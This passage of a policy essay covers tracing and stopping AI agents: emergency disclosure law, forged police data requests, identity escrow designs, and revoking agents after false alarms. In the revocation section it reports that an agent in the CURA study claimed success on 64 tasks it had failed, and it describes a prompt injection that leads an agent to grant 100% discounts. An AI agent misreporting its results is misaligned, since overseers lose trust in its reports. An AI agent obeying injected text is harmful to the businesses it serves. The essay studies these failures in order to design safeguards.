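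### Legal deadlines during a fast incident

They are still slow compared with an agent incident. The earlier hypothetical group of 1,200 agents would take more than a million actions in 8 hours. At Hugging Face, the intruders first ran their own commands 11½ hours after the first leak. Even if an emergency order had been available, an 8-hour reply would have arrived before then only if investigators had detected the leak, chosen the right company and delivered the order within 3½ hours. The reply to a 10-day order sent at the moment of the first leak would have been due more than a week after the attack ended.

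A disclosure may also identify only the next company to ask. For example, an issuer may know which deployer runs an agent, the deployer may know only a customer's internet address, and an internet provider may know who was using that address. Three orders, one after another, could take 24 hours in total in an emergency, or 30 days otherwise. If an order is incomplete or contains an obvious error, the company can ask for clarification. The authority then has up to five days to reply, and the company's deadline doesn't apply until the authority replies.

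Companies can respond sooner than the law requires, and a well-prepared one might do so in minutes. Judge-Raza advises them to have staff available around the clock for emergency orders. But responders can't count on learning a name in time to stop an agent that does its damage in an hour, so they should first block the credential and ask the issuer to forward a warning. Disclosure may help later in the day.

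An order to preserve data is useful much earlier. Companies covered by the Regulation must comply without undue delay and keep the data for 60 days, which the authority can extend by 30. If the authority confirms within that time that it has formally requested the data, the company must keep them for as long as the request takes. The order can refer to a username, login or other unique identifier, so police can secure the evidence before they know whose it is. They therefore have much less reason to rush to identify the person just to preserve evidence for a later trial.

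### Forged emergencies

When companies disclose customer data quickly in emergencies, people who fake an emergency can obtain it too. South China Morning Post's *Apple, Meta gave customer data to hackers posing as law enforcement officials* describes a campaign of forged requests that began as early as January 2021. In mid-2021, Apple and Meta gave the hackers customers' addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. Axios' *Apple, Meta gave info to hackers who forged legal request* (2022) reports that Snap received a similar request. Apple's guidelines, as quoted in Claims Journal's *Apple and Meta Gave User Data to Hackers* (2022), said only that the requesting officer's supervisor "may" be contacted to check the request.

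In November 2024, the FBI's *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* warned that criminals were selling access to stolen government email accounts, which buyers could use to send emergency data requests that appeared to come from the police. One criminal offered to teach the method for $100. KrebsOnSecurity found another who charged $1,000 to $3,000 for each successful request, offered refunds for failures, and claimed to control government accounts in more than 25 countries.

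Some forgeries fail, such as a request PayPal refused that gave a case number and legal code for a supposed child-trafficking investigation. The FBI advises companies to look for altered signatures and logos, and for laws that don't match the sender's country. If anything seems wrong, they should contact both the sender and the authority the sender claims to represent. Contacting the authority matters more when someone has stolen a real officer's account, because a reply to the original email would go to the thief.

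Law enforcement makes heavy use of emergency requests, but the available figures don't show how many are false. Between July and December 2023, Verizon got over 127,000 demands for customers' data from law enforcement, and over 36,000 of them were emergency requests. It provided records in response to about 90% of all demands and refused or had nothing to give for the rest. The rate for emergency requests alone could differ.

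Kodex, a company that screens such requests for technology firms, processed 1,597 emergency requests in about a year, and 485 of them (30%) failed a second check. Some of those may have come from real officers who made mistakes. Kodex also suspended nearly 4,000 law enforcement users in that period, 460 of them from US agencies.

In September 2026, the British financial company Revolut confirmed that it had given customer data to fraudsters who sent false requests from a genuine government email domain (Martin, 2026, *Revolut handed customer data to fraudsters using government email account*). The fraudsters seem to have targeted wealthy customers, many in the cryptocurrency business, and said they wanted Revolut to pay them to keep the data private. *Revolut Gave Customer Data to Scammers After Fake Government Requests* (Waqas, 2026) lists passports, verification selfies, account numbers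 and Bitcoin transaction records among the data. Revolut said that the fraud affected only a limited number of customers. The e-Evidence Regulation offers little protection against this kind of fraud because it doesn't cover financial services.

Requiring court papers doesn't solve the problem if nobody checks them. Verizon gave an alleged stalker a woman's address and phone logs after receiving a fake police request. 404 Media reports that the suspect then threatened the woman and drove with a knife to where he believed she lived. The request came from a Proton Mail account, which anyone can create. The digital-rights group EFF adds that the request named an officer who didn't exist and lacked a form that the state requires for search warrants. A phone call to the police department would probably have exposed the fraud.

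A widely reported agent incident would make forged disclosure requests more believable. Deployers and issuers would expect urgent requests from unfamiliar agencies, and a request that cited a real credential would look well informed, even though any service the agent had visited could know the credential's identifier.

### Approval first or review afterwards

The strongest reason to require a judge's approval first is that nobody can take back a disclosure, whereas an issuer can restore a credential it suspended by mistake. If a court rejects an emergency order after 48 hours, the police can delete the name from their files, but they have already read it and may have told others. Someone who forged an order to get the name won't delete it.

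A judge may also be the only outsider who can assess whether a request is justified. Pirlogea (2026), in *Speed Over Safeguards?*, points out that companies used to assess for themselves whether a disclosure was necessary and proportionate. Under the Regulation, they no longer see the authority's reasoning on this and have few grounds for objecting. The European Commission proposed letting companies refuse orders that clearly violated fundamental rights, and the European Parliament wanted to let them refuse clearly abusive ones, but lawmakers removed both provisions. Companies still receive the stated reasons for an emergency, so they can notice if those reasons are implausible.

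When an agent is involved, disclosure carries the added risk of naming the wrong person. Chan and colleagues warn that an attacker's agent could pass as someone else's, and that innocent users might lack the money or expertise to show that the ID system had failed. They advise investigators not to rely on an ID alone. Before approving a disclosure, a judge could ask for a second piece of evidence, such as a deployer's log that matches the harmful requests.

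If the police need a judge's approval to obtain the person's name, someone may die while they look for a judge. A judge who has ten minutes and hears only from the police may also approve nearly every request. A reviewer two days later can examine the logs, find out whether the name was useful, and perhaps hear from the person named. Later review may therefore be more thorough, but it can't prevent the police from receiving a name they should not have had.

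Much of this disagreement would be easier to settle if companies checked whether a request is genuine separately from whether it is justified. Checking that it is genuine may take a phone call. Suppose the call takes 20 minutes and 30% of requests are bad, as in the Kodex figures. If the call would catch all the bad ones, skipping it makes sense only when a 20-minute delay in a genuine case does at least 43% as much harm as a wrongful disclosure. That could be true when somebody is in immediate danger, but hardly ever when an agent is sending spam. A large company can also afford to make the calls. Verizon received 36,000 requests in six months, or about 200 a day, and calling about each one would take about 65 hours of staff time a day.

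When someone's life or physical safety is at risk and knowing who is behind an agent would help in the next few hours, the best rule is probably to let authorities obtain the name first and seek court approval within 48 hours. In other cases, including large thefts, a judge should approve the disclosure first. Banks can hold suspicious payments while the judge decides, and victims can sometimes recover money. This rule is close to the EU's rule for identity data, but it would also cover dangerous accidents. To adopt it, the United States would have to add a court review after each emergency disclosure.

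### Safeguards

Both sides have reason to want *authenticated requests*. Kodex makes officials register and gives higher ratings to those with a long record of valid requests, though criminals claim to sell Kodex accounts. The EU plans a secure network for exchanging orders. A week before the Regulation took effect, however, ComplexDiscovery listed the technical system as unfinished, and Judge-Raza expects some temporary channels. Authorities can still make voluntary requests outside the new system. Pirlogea recommends that companies encourage them to use the official certificates instead, which would make unusual requests easier to spot.

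Logs make later review possible. In the United States, the Attorney General must report to Congress each year the number of accounts from which the Department of Justice received emergency disclosures. That count excludes disclosures to state and local police. It also misses disclosures made in response to forged requests, because the data never reached the department. A deployer's own log should record who asked, what danger they described, how the deployer verified the request and what it disclosed. The authority should add to the log what it did with the name.

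*Notice* lets the person object. Under the EU rules, the authority must tell people without undue delay that it obtained their data and how they can challenge this, but it can postpone the notice to protect an investigation. *Demonstrating gaps in the e-Evidence Regulation* (2021), published by the digital-rights network EDRi with other groups, called for an automatic check by the company's own country, with the order suspended until the check is finished. The final law provides for this with many traffic and content orders outside emergencies, but not with orders for identity data. Section 2702 doesn't require notice. If the principal is the victim of a hijacking, the notice also serves as a warning, so there is seldom a good reason to postpone it.

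The Regulation's penalties mainly encourage disclosure. A company that fails to comply can be fined up to 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, while one that complies in good faith is protected from liability to its users. The Regulation sets no comparable fine for an authority that exaggerates an emergency. Pirlogea notes that it also leaves each member state to decide whether courts can use evidence from an invalid order. Excluding such evidence would give police a reason to be careful.

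The threat of a fine shouldn't stop a company from checking a suspicious order. An authority in the company's own member state can impose a fine only after recognising the order as enforceable, which can take up to five working days. It would be unlikely to recognise a forged order, and a company that spent 20 minutes calling the issuing authority would risk little.

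## Holding identities in escrow

A company that holds its customers' names can release one after a single forged request, as Verizon did. Escrow keeps the name available for genuine investigations without letting any one organisation release it. Services see only a pseudonym. An encrypted record links the pseudonym to the principal, and several trustees share control of the key and use it only under agreed conditions.

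*Identity Escrow* (Kilian and Petrank, 1997) introduced the idea. In its protocol, the user gives the service information from which an authorised third party could work out the user's identity. The service also gets a guarantee that the third party could do this. Without it, a dishonest user could supply a meaningless record, and nobody would notice until someone tried to open it. The third party plays no part in everyday transactions.

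For an agent, the issuer would check the principal's identity, encrypt the name with the trustees' public key and delete its own copy. If the issuer kept a copy, police could get the name from the issuer without going through the trustees. Even if the issuer deleted its copy, police could ask the deployer of a hosted agent, which usually knows its user. Escrow therefore protects people most when they run their own agents.

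Most of the past debate about escrow concerned the contents of messages. Identity escrow lets trustees reveal only who someone is, so a thief with the trustees' keys could not read anyone's correspondence but could still connect each name to what that person's agents had done.

### Splitting the key among five trustees

In a threshold design, *n* trustees each hold a share of the key, any *k* of them can open a record, and a smaller group learns nothing. Suppose *n* is 5 and *k* is 3. As in the earlier zero-knowledge example, the secret key is 7 and the public key is 13.

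To split the 7, take the formula 7 + *x* + *x*², in which the multipliers of *x* and *x*² (both 1 here) would normally be random. Each trustee gets the result for a different *x*, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11:

| Trustee | *x* | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court | 1 | 7 + 1 + 1 = 9 | 9 |
| Regulator | 2 | 7 + 2 + 4 = 13 | 2 |
| Issuer | 3 | 7 + 3 + 9 = 19 | 8 |
| Civil-liberties body | 4 | 7 + 4 + 16 = 27 | 5 |
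| Technical response team | 5 | 7 + 5 + 25 = 37 | 4 |

Three points determine a curve of this kind, so any three shares determine the key. For the first three trustees, the calculation is three times the court's share, minus three times the regulator's, plus the issuer's. That gives 27 − 6 + 8 = 29, and the remainder after dividing by 11 is the key, 7. The court and the regulator can learn nothing about the key by themselves, because they don't know the issuer's share and each of its 11 possible values gives a different key.

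If the trustees actually worked out the 7, whoever saw it could open every record. They can open a single record without doing so:

1. When the issuer encrypts a name, it picks a random number, say 4. It stores 2⁴ = 16 with the record and locks the name with 13⁴, which leaves 18 after dividing by 23. Someone who knew the key could recover the 18 by raising 16 to the power of 7.
2. Each trustee raises 16 to the power of its own share. The court gets 8, the regulator gets 3 and the issuer gets 12.
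3. The investigator combines these answers by the same rule, with multiplication in place of addition: 8³ × 12 ÷ 3³ leaves 18, which unlocks the name.

Nobody has seen the 7, and the 18 is useless for other records because the issuer picks a new random number for each. The trustees can also generate their shares jointly, so nobody ever holds the whole key.

### How many trustees should have to agree

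A higher *k* makes abuse harder but makes openings slower and less reliable. Suppose the five trustees take 10, 20, 40, 90 and 360 minutes to answer a request. Each has a 90% chance of being reachable on a working day and a 60% chance on a public holiday. Each also has a 5% chance of going along with a wrongful request, whether through corruption or because a forger has fooled it. If these chances are independent, the results are:

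| Trustees required | Time to open if all respond | Enough reachable, working day | Enough reachable, holiday | Wrongful request succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 minutes | over 99.9% | 99% | 23% |
| 2 | 20 minutes | over 99.9% | 91% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 40 minutes | 99% | 68% | 0.12% |
| 4 | 90 minutes | 92% | 34% | 0.003% |
| 5 | 6 hours | 59% | 8% | 0.00003% |

Requiring four trustees instead of three to open a record makes a wrongful opening almost 40 times less likely. But it also more than doubles the delay and halves the chance of opening a record on a holiday.

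The last column is too optimistic, because the trustees' mistakes won't be independent. If the other four trustees simply trust a court's signature, anyone who can forge it deceives all five, and raising *k* achieves little. Trustees protect people better when they check different things. For example, the response team could compare the service's logs with the credential, while the civil-liberties body considers whether investigators need the name.

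Of the ten possible groups of three trustees, four don't include the court, so the regulator, the issuer and the response team could unmask someone without a judge. The designers could prevent this by giving the court one half of the key and splitting the other half so that any two of the other four trustees can use it. But then nobody can be unmasked while the court is closed. Even on a working day, requiring the court lowers the chance of reaching enough trustees from 99% to 90%.

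When three of five trustees must agree to open the records, any three can block it by refusing. Their refusal may be the safeguard working as intended, but an attacker could also block access by taking three trustees' systems offline. If three trustees permanently lose their shares, nobody can open the records. Backups reduce that risk but give thieves more copies of the shares to steal.

### The Clipper chip

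The most famous escrow scheme, the Clipper chip, used two trustees and required both to cooperate. The US government proposed it in April 1993 as an encryption chip for phones and computers, designed by the National Security Agency. Blaze (2011) recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that AT&T had been about to sell a phone scrambler that would have defeated wiretaps. The government persuaded the company to use Clipper instead and agreed to buy a significant number of the devices, which cost over $1,000 each. No other company produced a full product based on the system.

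Each chip had its own secret "unit key". Before a call, it sent a 128-bit Law Enforcement Access Field, which contained three things:

- the chip's serial number (32 bits)
- the key for that call, encrypted with the unit key (80 bits)
- a checksum, for detecting an incorrect field (16 bits)

To listen to a call, police would intercept the field and decrypt it with a key common to all the chips, which would give them the chip's serial number. They would send that number to two escrow agencies, and each would return its share of the unit key. Police would combine the shares to unlock the key for the call. Neither agency could unlock it alone. But once police had a unit key, they could use it on every call they intercepted from that chip, whereas threshold trustees can open one record at a time.

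Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's Bell Labs, tested a related device that the NSA had supplied. He found that a receiving chip couldn't check the field's serial number or encrypted call key, because it didn't have the sender's unit key. It could check only the checksum, which had just 65,536 possible values, so a user could try fake fields on a chip until it accepted one, which took about that many attempts. Other Clipper devices would accept the fake too, and the call would be strongly encrypted, but police would find nothing useful in the field.

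Blaze wrote up the flaw in April 1994, and the *New York Times* reported it soon afterwards. Clipper was defunct by 1996, though the flaw was only one of many objections.

The flaw Blaze found let people use the system while opting out of escrow, without breaking the cipher or deceiving the escrow agencies. Kilian and Petrank's guarantee is meant to prevent this kind of opt-out. An agent can provide that guarantee with a zero-knowledge proof that its encrypted record contains the name the issuer checked. But the proof would still be valid for a wrong name if the principal showed the issuer someone else's passport.

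### The objections in *Keys under doormats*

After the FBI's director and Britain's prime minister had called for access to encrypted messages, 15 security experts set out the case against it in *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015). Their objections were about access to message contents, and some apply to identities more than others do.

**Old records stay exposed.** Modern messaging systems delete each key after use, so a thief who breaks in later can't read earlier messages. Escrowing messages requires someone to keep a key that can still open them. Identity escrow has the same weakness, since anyone who stole three of the five shares of the trustees' key could open every record encrypted with it. The trustees could limit the damage by switching to a new key each month and destroying each one after a year, but then nobody could trace an agent for harm from more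 than about a year ago.

**Keyholders can forge messages.** With many current encryption methods, a third party that holds the key can also write messages that appear to come from the sender. Identity escrow avoids this problem if only the agent holds its signing key.

**Complexity creates flaws.** Access to message contents would require changes by hundreds of thousands of developers around the world. Identity escrow is a smaller job because it affects only how issuers create credentials and how services check them. It would still have to connect many issuers, trustees and police forces.

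**Stored keys attract thieves.** Abelson and colleagues describe how intruders used a wiretapping function in a Greek phone company's equipment to spy on 100 senior members of the government, including the prime minister, for ten months in 2004 and 2005. At Telecom Italia, insiders appear to have enabled the wiretapping of 6,000 people. Engineers would normally keep these keys offline or split them among several holders, but Abelson and colleagues argue that this is impractical because police need rapid access.

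Identity escrow is much safer as a tool for later investigation than as part of the emergency response. Trustees who had to answer within minutes would keep their shares of the decryption key online and probably automate their approval. But an issuer can revoke a credential without opening any escrowed record, so trustees can usually take hours or days. That gives them time to keep their shares offline and have a person read each request.

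**Countries won't agree on who holds the keys.** Abelson and colleagues think this may be the greatest obstacle, and it applies fully to agents. A German user's agent might hold a credential from an issuer in Singapore and cause harm on an American website. If each of the three countries insisted on its own group of trustees who could open the record, the user's safety would depend on the most careless group.

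**Criminals would find escrow harder to avoid for agents than for private messages.** Someone who wants private messages can get software from a country that doesn't require escrow, but services could refuse agent credentials that lack a valid escrow record. A criminal would then have to steal an identity or pay someone to lend one.

Abelson and colleagues accept that escrow works tolerably on a smaller scale, such as when companies keep spare keys to employees' laptops. *Descriptions of Key Escrow Systems* (Denning, 1997) lists commercial designs such as AT&T's Crypto Backup, for encrypted documents. A trial of identity escrow would therefore be most likely to succeed within one country and one regulated industry, such as payments.

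*Harm reduction for cryptographic backdoors* (2021) argues that refusing all escrow can make abuse worse, because police who lack an official way into encrypted systems exploit secret software flaws without accountability. It favors an explicit mechanism with safeguards against undetected mass surveillance. For agents, the existing alternative to escrow is an urgent email to a deployer, which criminals have already learned to forge.

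### Making openings visible

Trustees can misuse their power for a long time if nobody outside knows how often they use it. US courts already have this problem with orders for customer data. Judges seal many of these orders to avoid warning the suspect, and Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, has found that courts often forget to unseal them, so they stay secret permanently. Published figures come mainly from companies such as Google, which reported 27,850 requests from US law enforcement in 2016, covering 57,392 accounts.

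Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, designed a public ledger for these orders. Adapted to identity escrow, it could work like this:

1. A judge signs an order to open one record and posts a *commitment* to the ledger. This can be a hash of the order together with a random number. Anyone can see that an order exists but not what it says, and the judge can't change it afterwards.
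2. The police send their request to the trustees and post a zero-knowledge proof that it matches the order.
3. Each trustee posts a proof that it applied its share to the record in the order and to no other.
4. When the seal expires, the judge publishes the order and the random number, and anyone can check them against the hash.

The third step is an addition for escrow. The second step would have helped against a Brooklyn prosecutor who forged judges' signatures for about a year to spy on a love interest, because no judge would have posted matching commitments. Frankle and colleagues' method also lets judges calculate national totals together without revealing individual cases, and they found it fast enough for the roughly 900 federal judges. *VAMS* (2018), which has a similar purpose, keeps signed requests for data in a log that should reveal any tampering. Auditors publish statistics from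 the log without linking one entry to another.

The ledger can also support delayed notice. If each entry shows when its seal expires, outsiders can press the court to publish the order on time. The issuer should forward a notice to the principal after, say, 90 days unless a judge extends the seal, so that an opening doesn't stay secret forever because a court forgot about it.

Limiting how many identities can be opened protects against mass unmasking. *Judge, Jury & Encryptioner* (2019) limits access to locked devices by making each request too much work for police to repeat for everyone. A set of custodians must approve the request before police can identify the "delegates" whose devices help to unlock the data, and police must then physically find them.

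A simpler method is to give each trustee a quota. Suppose each of the five trustees takes part in at most 20 openings a month. Each opening needs three trustees, so together they can open at most 33 records a month. If two trustees are corrupt and ignore the quota, every opening still needs at least one of the three honest trustees, so the limit rises to 60. If three are corrupt, there is no limit.

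Three corrupt trustees could also open records privately and post nothing. The proofs show that each recorded opening followed an order, but they can't rule out unrecorded ones. Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that technology alone can't make a ledger match events in the real world. Kaptchuk's *Abuse-Resistant Government Backdoors* argues for a stronger rule, under which the key is mathematically unusable unless the warrant complies with policy and an audit trail exists. *Abuse Resistant Law Enforcement Access Systems*, by Green, Kaptchuk and Van Laer, studies how to build systems that resist both dishonest operators and the theft of escrow keys. Trustees could approximate Kaptchuk's rule by keeping their shares in tamper-resistant devices that respond only to requests already on the ledger, although everyone would then depend on the devices' makers.

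### China's system for agents

The most developed recent proposal comes from China. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, describe a national identity system for agents that was due to launch in the third quarter of 2026. They include the system's architect and staff of state bodies that help to run it, and they are unusually frank about its weaknesses. It works as follows:

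1. The principal passes an identity check, including a face scan, with the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. The ministry sends a reference number, without the name, to the State Information Center, a separate government body.
2. The center links that number to the public key of each of the principal's agents. It gives each agent a credential stating that a verified principal stands behind it.
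3. Services that require accountability check the credential at every call and keep a record. They see neither the name nor the reference number.
4. To identify the principal, a legal authority orders the center to hand over the reference number, then orders the ministry to match it to a name.

As with Clipper, an investigator must go through two government bodies. Here, though, the second safeguard is only procedural, because neither body holds a cryptographic share and no technical control stops them from complying with an improper order. Using the system is voluntary under current law, but pressure to join will grow if more services require it.

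He and colleagues argue that some route to a responsible person is necessary, because an agent that nobody could ever trace would give its principal immunity. They also set out the main objections to their own design:

- The Chinese state can compel both bodies, so the split doesn't protect anyone from the state.
- Each body can log its own step, but no overseer can currently combine the logs to check a whole trace.
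- The person receives no notice of a disclosure made during legal proceedings.
- One identity check lets a person link any number of agents, so a criminal can pay somebody to pass it once and then run many agents under that name.
- Officials could gradually extend tracing from serious crimes to minor offences and routine surveillance.
- Victims can't find out for themselves who harmed them and have to rely on the authorities.

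They also reply to the arguments in *Keys under doormats*. They think that the split removes the single target, and that relying on separate institutions instead of a new cryptographic protocol partly addresses the objection about complexity. They concede that they have no technical answer to the concern that building such a system normalizes government access.

The first reply is overstated, because a thief who copied both databases could identify every principal. The reference numbers don't change, so the two thefts could even be years apart. Threshold trustees can do better by regularly replacing their shares with new ones for the same key, so that shares stolen before a replacement can't be combined with shares stolen after it.

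He and colleagues admit that a threshold design would resist abuse better. They chose the institutional split because the ministry's identity service already worked that way. They also doubt that threshold trustees would be independent, since a government would probably appoint them. The 3-of-5 example has this weakness too, because a government that controlled the court and the regulator would need only one more trustee, and it might be able to win over the issuer by threatening its licence. At least three of the five would need to be able to refuse the government safely, which may mean choosing some from abroad.

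He and colleagues propose deciding where escrow is acceptable by asking whether people have more to fear from companies or from the state. They consider escrow suitable where companies are the greater threat, but only if courts actually restrain the authority that does the tracing. They advise against escrow where courts don't, and leave open whether China's do. They also predict that countries with strong courts will refuse tracing requests from countries without them, which would split the market for agents between the two groups.

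### Other recent designs

*VeilAudit* (2025) uses a true threshold, but for blockchains. It encrypts each user's main public key to a committee, which can decrypt it only after someone submits valid evidence and enough members vote to proceed. Learning the public key doesn't let anyone forge the user's signature or take their money. Investigators may still have to find out whose key it is. If the vote is public, it could also warn the suspect.

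Proposals for personhood credentials, which show that a real person stands behind an account, mostly try to avoid holding names that could be released. *Personhood credentials* (2024) recommends that issuers store as little identifying information as possible, and warns that governments may be able to force companies to hand over existing records. *Clear Human Web* (2026) instead limits how many identities each person can have on a site. People could still rent out their identities, and the state could cut someone off by revoking the underlying ID.

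This approach gives the best protection against forged requests and overreaching governments, but it leaves a robbed user with nobody to sue. Services could reasonably accept it for agents that read, search or post, and require escrow only for agents that move money or sign contracts. Escrow would then hold records only for the smaller group of people whose agents could do harm that courts can remedy.

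## Wrongful revocation, collateral damage and abuse

Escrow trustees can usually take days to consider a request because the agent has already stopped. Whoever stops the agent has much less time and will sometimes stop the wrong agent.

### False alarms

Serious faults are rare, so even an accurate detector flags mostly healthy agents. If 100 of 10 million agents are faulty, a detector that flags 99% of the faulty ones and 0.1% of the healthy ones raises 99 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so only about 1% of its alarms are correct. If it checks every agent daily and its errors on different days are unrelated, a healthy agent has a 31% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

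Real detectors make far more mistakes. The best detector in *StepShield* (2026) uses a language model as a judge. It caught 95.4% of rogue agents and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the others. In the paper's test set, where 8.1% of the agents are rogue, about 60% of its alarms would be right. Among the 10 million agents, the same error rates would produce 95 true alarms and 560,000 false ones.

Test results can understate how many of a detector's alarms are false. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), at least 97% of a detector's flags were right, but only because 87% of the test runs had failed. Most flags would be false at realistic failure rates, according to the paper. The detector also became less accurate when the agent's settings changed, until the researchers recalibrated it. An issuer should therefore trust alarms less just after a model update.

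### Whether to stop an agent before confirming the fault

After an alarm, the issuer can stop the agent immediately or investigate first. Let *p* be the probability that the agent is faulty. Let *H* be the harm that an immediate stop would avert if it is, compared with waiting for confirmation, and let *C* be the cost of stopping a healthy agent. Stopping immediately is better when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*.

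At *p* = 0.1, the harm averted must be more than nine times the harm a wrongful stop causes. For the first detector, where *p* is about 0.01, the multiple is about 100. *Removable Defects* (2026) derives a similar rule, in which the threshold for acting depends on the ratio of the waste from a false alarm to the loss from a miss.

*H* covers only the harm done while waiting for confirmation, so faster confirmation weakens the case for acting first. If a faulty agent does $100 of damage a minute, stopping it immediately prevents $2,000 of damage when confirmation takes 20 minutes, but only $200 when it takes two.

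A second detector with the same error rates could provide that confirmation. If its errors were independent of the first one's, both detectors would flag about 98 faulty agents and 10 healthy ones, and *p* would rise from 1% to 91%. But both might react to the same unusual but harmless behavior, such as a rush of purchases before a holiday, in which case the second would add little.

Asking an agent whether it succeeded is not a good check. In *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026), an agent attempted 361 tasks on a desktop computer. It failed 71 of them, and ended 64 of those by claiming success.

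A reversible quarantine changes the calculation because mistakes cost less. Suppose that wrongly revoking a healthy agent's credential costs its user $1,000 in lost work and replacement. A 30-minute quarantine costs $20 and averts 90% of the harm that revocation would. The table shows how large *H* must be to justify each choice:

| Chance that the agent is faulty | Revocation beats doing nothing | Quarantine beats doing nothing | Revocation beats quarantine |
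|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $99,000 | $2,200 | $970,200 |
| 10% | $9,000 | $200 | $88,200 |
| 50% | $1,000 | $22 | $9,800 |
| 90% | $111 | $2.50 | $1,089 |

At 10%, quarantine is the best choice for any harm between $200 and $88,200. Having quarantine as an option justifies acting on much weaker evidence, but it also makes full revocation harder to justify, because revocation costs another $980 and prevents only the remaining tenth of the harm.

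Experiments with other kinds of intervention also show that the response matters as much as the detector. *RESCUE* (2026) studied alarms for AI-controlled robots. Intervening was worthwhile only if the false-alarm rate stayed below 1.01% for one robot model and 0.45% for another. The actual rates were 7.25% and 7.04%, so acting on the alarms did more harm than good.

Kumar and colleagues had a similar false-alarm rate, 6.6%, but got a better result. Stopping every flagged run would have lost about 19 of the agent's 290 successes. When a stronger model instead took over planning for flagged tasks, the number of fully solved tasks rose to 305. Both experiments measured the agent's performance, not harm to other people.

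### Stopping an agent halfway through a task

Quarantining an agent does little harm only if its work can wait. An issuer can restore the agent's credential, but by then the agent may have missed an opportunity.

Suppose the recommendation agent is booking a trip and has paid for a non-refundable flight. It is about to reserve the last hotel room when the issuer suspends its credential. Half an hour later the credential works again, but someone else has the room. Within one company, a database can group changes into a transaction and undo them all if one fails, but an airline and a hotel rarely have such an arrangement.

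Chan and colleagues propose rollbacks, which void or undo an agent's actions. Until services offer rollbacks, the deployer of a suspended agent could cancel its bookings and reclaim its payments. The agent shouldn't do this itself, because an attacker who had hijacked it could cancel things the user wanted.

Other systems may also depend on the agent. If a shop's stock-checking agent stops answering, for example, its purchasing agent might take the silence to mean that the shelves are empty and order stock the shop doesn't need. Saul (2025), who leads a team at Amazon Web Services that helps customers with security incidents, describes such damage from experience in *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems*. Killing an agent can corrupt the systems that use its output, and containment sometimes does more damage than the attacker. Saul advises companies to work out beforehand which business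 functions each agent supports, what damage each way of containing it would do, and who has the authority to accept that damage.

For some agents, any interruption is dangerous. A hospital may use one to pass urgent laboratory results to doctors. A blind person may rely on one to read websites and fill in forms, and could lose access to a bank and a pharmacy at the same time. A company may use one to watch for intruders, who would benefit if it were suspended. Security agents are also likely to cause false alarms, since they scan networks and test passwords much as attackers do.

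Exempting these agents from revocation would be a mistake, because attackers would try to obtain the exemption. Hospital and security agents should instead need a fallback before they are granted a credential. The fallback could be trained staff or a reserve agent from a different supplier, which would keep working if the issuer revoked every agent from the first supplier. Making a disabled person pay for two agents would be unfair, so essential services should keep a telephone line or another human alternative.

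### Graduated responses

An issuer can often limit the harm without stopping the agent completely:

| Restriction | Harm it limits | What a faulty agent can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Slower rate | Spam and overloaded services | Make one large payment |
| Read-only access | Payments, posts and deletions | Collect confidential data |
| Loss of one tool | Misuse of that tool | Misuse its other tools |
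| Full cutoff | Anything at services that check credentials | Act elsewhere and finish queued work |

An issuer can impose any of these restrictions without trying the milder ones first. For example, an agent that is emptying bank accounts should lose its payment tool at once.

*ServiceNow says AI agent kill switches need business context* (Anthony, 2026) reports two examples from Bhakti Pitre, an executive at the software company ServiceNow. An agent that has stopped producing results may need only a pause, but Pitre would "pull the plug" if a prompt injection made an agent give 100% discounts when its limit is 10%. Removing only the discount tool would stop the known loss and let the agent keep answering customers' questions. But Pitre's choice is probably right if the agent has other powerful tools, because the attacker may use those next.

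Partial restrictions also help with diagnosis, because if complaints stop when an agent loses one tool, the investigator knows to examine how the agent used that tool. And they let an automated system respond within seconds while a person decides whether to do more.

Relying services would have to support partial access. A service that recognises only "valid" and "revoked" can't limit an agent to read-only access. Recording more levels would take little extra data. A revocation list with two bits per credential instead of one could record four levels of access, and would take 250 kilobytes for a million agents. Getting unrelated services to agree on what each level means would be harder.

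People can also be careless about imposing a restriction because it is mild. Slowing down 10,000 healthy agents may seem harmless to the person who orders it, but it delays the agents' users, few of whom will know whom to ask for an explanation.

### DigiCert's missed deadline

In July 2024 a large certificate authority, DigiCert, had to revoke tens of thousands of website certificates within a day. It took five days.

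Before issuing a certificate, an authority must check that the customer controls the web address. In one method, DigiCert gives the customer a random string to publish in a record. If the string is part of the record's own address, it must begin with an underscore. After a redesign that began in 2019, one path through DigiCert's software neither added the underscore nor checked for it.

In *DigiCert*, an incident report the company filed with Mozilla, Rowley counted 83,267 affected certificates belonging to 6,807 customers. The count was too high because DigiCert's records didn't show which customers had included the underscore anyway.

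DigiCert (2024) told customers that the danger was practically negligible because a random string would almost never match a real address. A participant in the discussion under Rowley's report explained that this was wrong because some services let anyone create an address under a shared domain unless it begins with an underscore. Without the underscore, an attacker could have created the required record and obtained a certificate for a domain that belonged to someone else.

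The rules come from the CA/Browser Forum, an association of certificate authorities and browser makers. Since CA/Browser Forum (2018) introduced graduated deadlines, authorities have had 24 hours to revoke certificates for the most serious reasons and up to five days for many others. When there is no immediate threat of misuse, the longer limit protects customers who can't replace a certificate quickly. The 24-hour rule applies to certificates issued after faulty checks of who controls an address, and DigiCert warned its customers that "No extensions or delays are permitted". DigiCert had reason to be strict, because a month earlier Google had announced that Chrome would stop trusting another authority, Entrust, partly for revoking certificates late.

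According to *DigiCert* (Rowley, 2024), a second report about the delay, DigiCert disclosed the problem at 02:17 UTC on 29 July. It took 20 hours to compile the list and notify customers, and started the 24-hour countdown only then, at 22:36 UTC. Some customers mistook the email for phishing, and others didn't see it in time.

On 30 July, operators of critical infrastructure, telecommunications networks, cloud services and healthcare systems told DigiCert that they couldn't replace their certificates without serious interruptions. CISA's *DigiCert Certificate Revocations* (2024) warned the public of temporary disruptions to websites and applications. When DigiCert consulted browser makers, Google's Chrome team replied that it had no power to grant exceptions and that DigiCert was best placed to weigh the risks.

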